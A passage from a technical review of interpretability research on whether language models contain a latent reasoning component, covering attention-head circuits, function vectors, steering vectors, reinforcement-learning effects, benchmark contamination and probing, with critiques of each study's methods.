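Han and colleagues scored only feed-forward neurons, so they could have missed reasoning in the attention heads. *A Implies B* (2024) describes a logic problem where these heads seem to do most of the reasoning. The problem gives two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts: A is true, B is false and D is true. The model should begin its proof with the fact that proves the answer, which is "A" if the question is about C and "D" if it is about E.

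The researchers changed the question from C to E and used patching to find the parts of the model that redirected the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, they found four groups of heads that worked in sequence:

1. The first group finds the rule that ends in C.
2. The second moves this information to the place where the answer begins.
3. The third attends to the relevant facts.
4. The fourth picks out A.

Most of the feed-forward layers had little effect.

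To check that the circuit was sufficient, the researchers let 13 heads process the question about C while all the other heads kept their activations from the question about E. The model's preference for the right answer was 94% as strong as normal. Without either the heads that find the rule or those that pick the answer, the model responded as if the question had been about E. The researchers froze only attention heads in this test, so the feed-forward layers could still have contributed.

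Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B had similar groups of heads. Gemma-2-27B also had heads that responded to the words "and" and "or", and replacing one word with the other in the rule strongly affected the answer through these heads. They look more like logic than the other heads do. The two smaller models were less accurate with "and", so the researchers studied them only with "or", where the model just has to find a true fact among the rule's conditions.

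Finding the relevant statement and copying from it would help with almost any question about a text. The researchers tested the circuit on only one kind of problem, so we can't tell whether it is a logic component or a way of looking things up. One could disable the 13 heads and ask, "Anna's hat is red. Ben's coat is blue. What colour is Anna's hat?" If the model also failed this question, the heads would be for retrieval. If it answered correctly but got worse at syllogisms and code, that would much more strongly support a broader logic component.

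### "If" and "all"

Even within logic, a model may process different rules in different ways. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) compared conditional rules ("If Dave is nice then he is happy") with universal ones ("All blue things are nice") in GPT-2, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek code model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Fine-tuning raised the models' accuracy on such problems, which had three possible answers, from between 27% and 45% to at least 93%.

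Chauhan and colleagues then replaced the activation of one word, such as "happy", with that of another, such as "great", and checked whether the model answered as if the rule had contained the new word. With conditional rules in GPT-2, it did so about half the time in the first layer but only about 5% of the time by layer 6. With universal rules, the answers matched the new word at least 40% of the time in every layer of all three models. They conclude that the models stop using the end of an "if" rule early but keep using the end of an "all" rule in later layers.

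The 40% figure probably doesn't support this. After the last layer, the model has no attention left to carry a changed word to the position where it answers, so a replacement there should have no effect. If 40% of the answers still matched, the model would probably have given those answers anyway. In DeepSeek and Gemma, the figure for universal rules was constant across the layers, which suggests that the replacement had little effect at any layer. Reporting how often the answers matched without a replacement would settle this.

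The questions differed as well. In the published examples, the model has to deduce the answer to "Is Dave great?" from the conditional rule and a fact, but it may not need deduction to answer "Are all blue things great?" because the prompt contains nearly the same sentence.

A second experiment replaced the output of one whole layer with that of another. This did more harm with conditional rules than with universal ones, and the researchers speculate that conditionals are harder. They also acknowledge that the effects may come from processing grammar rather than from reasoning. The study therefore gives little reason to believe that "if" and "all" have separate components. A cleaner comparison would express the same rule both ways, as in "If something is blue, it is nice" and "All blue things are nice", and ask the same question about each.

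### Is reasoning located in the output projection?

*Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025) suggests that reasoning depends mainly on the output projection, a matrix at the end of each attention part that combines what the heads have copied. The paper calls it "the single or at least the most important module" for reasoning and conjectures that the rest of the model mainly handles conversation.

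The first piece of evidence comes from comparing ordinary models with versions trained further on worked reasoning. In models with 14 billion and 32 billion weights, the output projections changed at least twice as much as any other part. But the part that changes most may not be the part that does the reasoning, since changing one part can alter how the model uses others.

Next, Shao and Wu copied only the attention output projections from a reasoning model into a 1.5-billion-weight maths model. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME maths competition rose from 6.7% to 20.0%, close to the reasoning model's 23.3%. Copying the feed-forward parts or the other attention matrices reduced it to zero. The gain is striking because the combined model had no further training, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the model went from two correct answers to six. Even if it solved the original two again, McNemar's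 test gives p = 0.125, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The gain also disappeared in models with 7 billion or more weights, although their answers still became longer. The small model's average answer more than doubled in length. The output projections may therefore have transferred a tendency to write longer solutions, which helped the small model on a few problems.

Shao and Wu trained selected parts of larger models on 1,000 worked solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems that each version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved. MATH-500 contains competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. For every trained version, training also adjusted the normalisation settings, which rescale the vectors between parts of the model.

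| Parts trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| Input and output vocabulary only | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| The same, plus output projections | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| The same, plus all other attention matrices | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| Everything | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

Training the output projections was enough to match full training on AIME and nearly enough on MATH-500, but produced only a third of the gain on GPQA. A model can therefore improve a great deal while most of its weights stay fixed, which could help reduce the compute needed for training. But Shao and Wu didn't train a version with the output projections fixed and the feed-forward parts free to change. That version might have improved just as much, so the results don't show that the output projections are special.

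The last test was an ablation. Shao and Wu set different matrices to zero in layers 5 to 30 of a 64-layer model and looked at whether it could still hold a conversation. It could without the output projections, but not without the feed-forward matrices. They take this as evidence that conversation depends on the other parts. Yet the model also conversed without the value matrices, which prepare the information that the heads copy, and the formula for attention explains why:

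attention output = W_o × [attention weights × (W_v x)]

Here W_o is the output projection, W_v is the value matrix, and x represents the incoming vectors. Setting either matrix to zero makes the attention output zero, so the two ablations are the same intervention and the test can't single out the output projection. It suggests only that this model could hold a simple conversation without any attention output in those layers. The published result comes from one conversation, though the researchers saw similar patterns in others.

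More importantly, they didn't report whether the model could still reason after this ablation. They could have tested this by running the ablated model on MATH-500 and comparing the result with ablations of the value matrices, the feed-forward parts and random weights.

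## Checking whether the ability can be switched on without the format

Disabling units shows what a model relies on when it succeeds, but the "logic core" claim is mostly about failures, where the model supposedly has the ability and the wrong format leaves it unused. If that is right, researchers should be able to activate the ability without the right format. To test this, they could record the internal signal that a good format produces, insert it while the model reads a problem in a bad format, and see whether the model then solves it.

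The inserted signal must not contain the solution to the problem being tested, which may have happened when Naganna and colleagues copied activations between formats. Averaging the signal over many other problems avoids this. One fixed vector can't hold the answers to hundreds of new problems, so if adding it raises accuracy on them, the model must be computing most of each solution itself.

### Function vectors

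Two groups, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues, developed a method of this kind in 2023. They showed that a single vector can replace the worked examples in a prompt. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, build such "function vectors" in much the same way as Todd and colleagues:

1. Give the model prompts with examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". Record what each attention head outputs at the last token, and average this over the prompts.
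2. Spoil the examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". The model no longer has a pattern to follow, so "dirty" becomes less likely.
3. Patch each head's average from the good prompts into the spoiled prompt, one head at a time, and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises.
4. Add up the average outputs of the few heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector v.

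To use the vector, the researchers give the model a new word without examples and change the last token's vector h at some layer to

h + αv

where α sets the strength. If the model then writes the opposite of the new word, v must have carried something like the instruction "give the opposite". It can't have carried the answer, which the model still had to find. This is close to what kenshin9000_ meant by activating an ability.

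*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) replicated the main results on Qwen3 models but couldn't make function vectors work in Gemma 3 without examples. The researchers suspect that the vectors were too weak compared with Gemma's large internal values. In Qwen3, the effective vectors came almost entirely from the colons in the prompt. If models prepare the task signal at particular punctuation marks, this may partly explain why changing a separator can change scores so much.

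### Moving the vector to another format

Opiełka and colleagues extracted vectors for seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and cause and effect, from three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. For the same relation, the open-question and multiple-choice vectors were nearly at right angles (cosine similarity near 0). Vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, apparently even when they stood for different relations.

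The researchers then tried to steer the models with these vectors. Each prompt gave three examples of one relation, such as opposites, followed by two translations into French. Left alone, the models tended to continue translating. Given "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The table shows which token gained most when the researchers added a vector for opposites, and by how many percentage points:

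| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions, French | start of a French word for "sweet", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The "concept vectors" in the last column come from other attention heads, which the researchers chose because they responded similarly to the same relation in every format. The vectors had much the same effect whichever format they came from, as a signal for a format-independent component should. They could strengthen a relation that the prompt already showed, but they had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples.

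The "logic core" claim is harder to defend because the signal that starts the task depends on the input format, and the other signal, which is independent of format, can't start the task. However, when Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, they found that the same function-vector heads mattered. The formats may therefore share some components that need a different signal in each format.

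*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found better transfer. In six models, a function vector worked as well in a new style of prompt (symbolic instead of natural, for instance) as in the style it came from. Average accuracy for base Llama 3.1 was 42.4% within a style and 43.8% across styles, and no model showed a significant difference between the two. The paper concludes that function vectors carry an abstract instruction that doesn't depend on style.

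The two results may be compatible. Rewording a template probably leaves the answer as a word, whereas multiple choice changes it to a letter in brackets. The vectors may therefore fail to transfer only because they also control how the model writes its answer. Multiple-choice questions that require the chosen word instead of its letter could test this.

The signal also transfers well in translation. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) took vectors from models translating English into one language and found that the vectors also promoted correct translations into several others. Removing the vector harmed translation but not general performance. The three models had only two to three billion weights, and the study focused on single words.

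These experiments show that an inserted signal can start a task. But finding an opposite or a translation is closer to looking something up than to reasoning, so the tasks don't need a logic component.

### Steering base models to reason

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to do the same for mathematical reasoning. A "thinking model" is one that developers have trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers asked whether this training teaches the model new skills or only when to use skills the base model already has.

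The researchers collected 430,122 sentences of reasoning from thinking models and sorted them automatically by the kind of step they contained, such as checking a result or backtracking from a failed approach. For each kind, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, made the model more likely to write such a step. They also trained a general vector on random samples of reasoning, to capture what the samples had in common.

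The base model then wrote solutions while a thinking model read along. At each token, software used the thinking model's activations to decide which kind of step should come next, and added the matching vector to the base model. It steered 12% of the tokens in the most successful case. The researchers report the share of the performance gap that steering recovered:

R = (steered − base) / (thinking − base)

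The results on MATH-500, the set of competition problems, were as follows, in percentages. The R1-Distill models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B learned through reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Thinking model | Base | Steered | Thinking | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7 |
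| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91 |

On school maths problems, steering raised Llama's accuracy from 37.8% to 63.4%, closing 56% of its gap. The larger Qwen models already solved more than 90% of those problems, so they had little gap to close.

Most of the 91% doesn't depend on timing. With only the general vector, the same base model scored 76.8%, gaining 13.4 of the 21 points. Choosing the kind of step at random gave 77.8%, and replacing the trained vectors for each kind with random ones gave 77.2%. So using the right vectors at the right moments added about seven points. The title's claim that thinking models "learn when" rests mainly on those seven points. Some of them may be noise, since Qwen2.5-32B without steering scored 59.4% in one comparison and 63.4%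 in the other.

The general vector is the more interesting result for the question of gating. If one fixed vector can raise accuracy by 13 points, the base model probably had some ability it wasn't using. But the vector may have made a fairly simple change, such as getting the model to write longer solutions or to end with an answer the scoring program could read.

The thinking model may also have supplied part of the solution. The software tried each vector at several strengths and over several stretches of text, then kept the token to which the thinking model assigned the highest probability. If it chose among eight versions each time, each choice could pass up to three bits of information to the base model. A 500-token solution with 12% of its tokens steered would involve 60 choices, or up to 180 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only about ten bits.

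Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors contain too little information to produce the right tokens for hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors themselves, but a long series of choices by a model that can solve the problem can contain enough. It would help to look separately at problems that the thinking model gets wrong on its own. If steering still helped the base model solve many of those, leaked answers couldn't explain the improvement.

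Other steering results give less support to the idea of a ready-made ability. An earlier paper by the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), increased and reduced behaviours such as backtracking in thinking models. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) calculated backtracking vectors from both a base model and its reasoning version. The vectors were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74, and either one could make the reasoning model backtrack, but neither had this effect on the base model. The base model apparently represented something relevant to backtracking, but only the further training connected it to the behaviour.

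These results may differ from Venhoff and colleagues' because each group obtained its vectors differently. A vector calculated from activations represents something the model already does. A vector trained to produce certain text can point in any direction that produces that text, including one the model never uses, so training it is closer to light fine-tuning.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B write out their reasoning on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. They then copied the internal state at each token of that reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Most copies failed, but for almost every question, at least one recovered the answer.

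This is weaker evidence than it sounds for an ability that only needs the right signal, because each question had about 200 states to try. Even if each state had only a 2% chance of working, about 98% of questions would have at least one success. States from late in the reasoning may also already contain the answer. The exceptions were mostly in the hardest tasks, including tracking shuffled objects and logical deduction, where a logic component should have helped most.

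### Training that selects what a model already does

Reinforcement learning can also bring out an ability by making some of the model's existing ways of answering more common. Suppose a model writes Python for 30% of problems and solves 60% of those. It writes prose for the rest and solves 20% of those, so its overall accuracy is 32%. If training makes it write Python every time, accuracy could rise to 60% without the model learning any new mathematics.

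*Echo Chamber* (2025) tested this with models of 150 million and one billion weights, pretrained on controlled mixtures of general mathematical text and several question-and-answer datasets in different proportions. Reinforcement learning then amplified what was in effect one of the formats the model had learned and suppressed the others. Training on school maths also improved results on harder competition problems.

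The experiment supports kenshin9000_'s view that pretraining determines which formats are available later. It also shows why a failure after such training is hard to interpret, since a model that no longer answers in a certain format may once have been able to. However, the format that prevailed was a way of writing answers, so the result doesn't show whether an input format can activate the same ability.

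A better-known 2025 experiment, *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with rewards that contained no information about which answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate that followed, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

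Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so Qwen must already have had the ability in some form. The original explanation was that training made Qwen use code-style reasoning more often, which worked well for it. Random rewards can do this because the training algorithm limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% of the token's current probability. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach, so the limit only ever blocks decreases, in this case those below 68%. This makes probable tokens more probable still, so if Qwen already tended to write code, it would do so more often.

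Later work has challenged this explanation, most seriously by finding that Qwen had probably seen the test problems. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains, and the gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training activates recall of stored answers at the expense of general reasoning.

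According to another reply covered in the review, the limit's effect is too small to matter, and models other than Qwen also improve. The prompt may also have contributed to Qwen's gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that earlier work omitted Qwen's usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen-Math's starting score depends heavily on such details. When the starting score is low, training can recover points that a better prompt would have gained without training.

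*Checking the Checkers* describes the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, limits and models. That seems right about what caused the gains, but the MATH-500 results are poor evidence for or against hidden reasoning.

The same problem affects Venhoff and colleagues' results. Steering recovered more than half of the gap on MATH-500 in the larger Qwen models, but only 3.5% in Llama, which doesn't seem to have memorised the problems. However, the contamination test used a different Qwen2.5 model, and Llama's gain on school maths suggests that steering can do more than bring out memorised answers. Repeating the steering on problems written after the models' release would test whether memorisation explains the gains.

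### When a model holds the logic but answers wrongly

*When Decodability Is Not Enough* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, September 2026) reportedly found that probes could read logical structure from the models' hidden states, or internal vectors, while the models' answers were near chance. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) cites the paper in its discussion of probes. A probe can succeed where the model fails for several reasons, so this result does not prove that a "logic core" is present and only needs activating.

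A probe may detect something simpler than logic. If valid arguments in a test contain "not" less often than invalid ones, a probe can do well by detecting "not". *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) shows how to guard against this. Its arguments start from a rule such as "if A, then B" and add a fact that affirms or denies A or B. We can conclude B from A, and "not A" from "not B", but nothing follows from B or from "not A". Validity therefore depends on the combination of which statement the fact mentions and whether it denies that statement. The 10,720 items also balance validity against whether B is affirmative or negative, and separate test sets measure how well the results generalise.

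Even a sound probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the model represents validity along a direction d in its vectors, and a later unit responds to w · h, where h is the current vector. If w and d are at right angles, changing h along d has no effect on that unit. A probe can still detect validity perfectly, because training can fit the probe to d. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore describes probing as giving an upper bound on the information a model could use.

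*Representation Without Control* (2026) studied the realization effect in a Gemma model. In people, this effect means taking different risks after losses on paper than after losses they have actually taken. A probe could use the model's activations to distinguish the relevant conditions, but steering with that signal failed to control the model's choices. The researchers conclude that evidence from behaviour, probes and interventions should count separately. They don't know whether the gap between the probe and steering results is specific to this effect, to numerical answers or to Gemma.

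The model's output may also contain more information than its accuracy suggests. For example, a model might give the answer "valid" a probability of 90% when an argument is valid and 70% when it isn't. Because of this bias towards "valid", it would always give that answer and score 50% on a balanced test. But its logic would be fine, since raising the threshold for "valid" to 80% would classify every argument correctly.

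*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested for something similar in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. It compared a decoder trained on the model's final internal state with one trained on the scores the model gave to the 25 possible answers. Late in training, the internal-state decoder had no detectable advantage on the problems the model got wrong. So when a probe does better than the model's top answer, that doesn't prove the model fails to pass the information on to its output scores. The test was exploratory, with only 20 training examples per answer, so it could easily have missed a real advantage.

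Stronger models seem to use their representation of validity. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models judged validity correctly 81% to 91% of the time without written reasoning. With written reasoning, all ten models in the study exceeded 89%. Adding a vector for plausibility could change the models' judgements of validity, and adding one for validity could change their judgements of plausibility. The two directions were strongly aligned, which would explain why models tend to accept believable conclusions that don't follow. The models use the logical information, but they combine it with plausibility, which is irrelevant to validity.

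Changing the answer with a validity vector still wouldn't show that the model can reason in a weak format. Adding "valid" to every argument should make the model call more of them valid, whether or not they are. To test for usable ability, researchers could amplify what the model has already worked out:

h + β(d · (h − h̄))d

where d is the validity direction with length 1, h̄ is the average vector and β sets the strength. This pushes each argument further in the direction it already leans, so the experimenter never supplies the answer. The direction should come from arguments written as formulas, and the test from different arguments written as stories. If accuracy on the stories rose close to the level for formulas, the model's logical signal in the weak format was probably correct but too faint. If a probe could still read validity from the stories and accuracy stayed at chance for every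 β, the later layers probably can't use that information.
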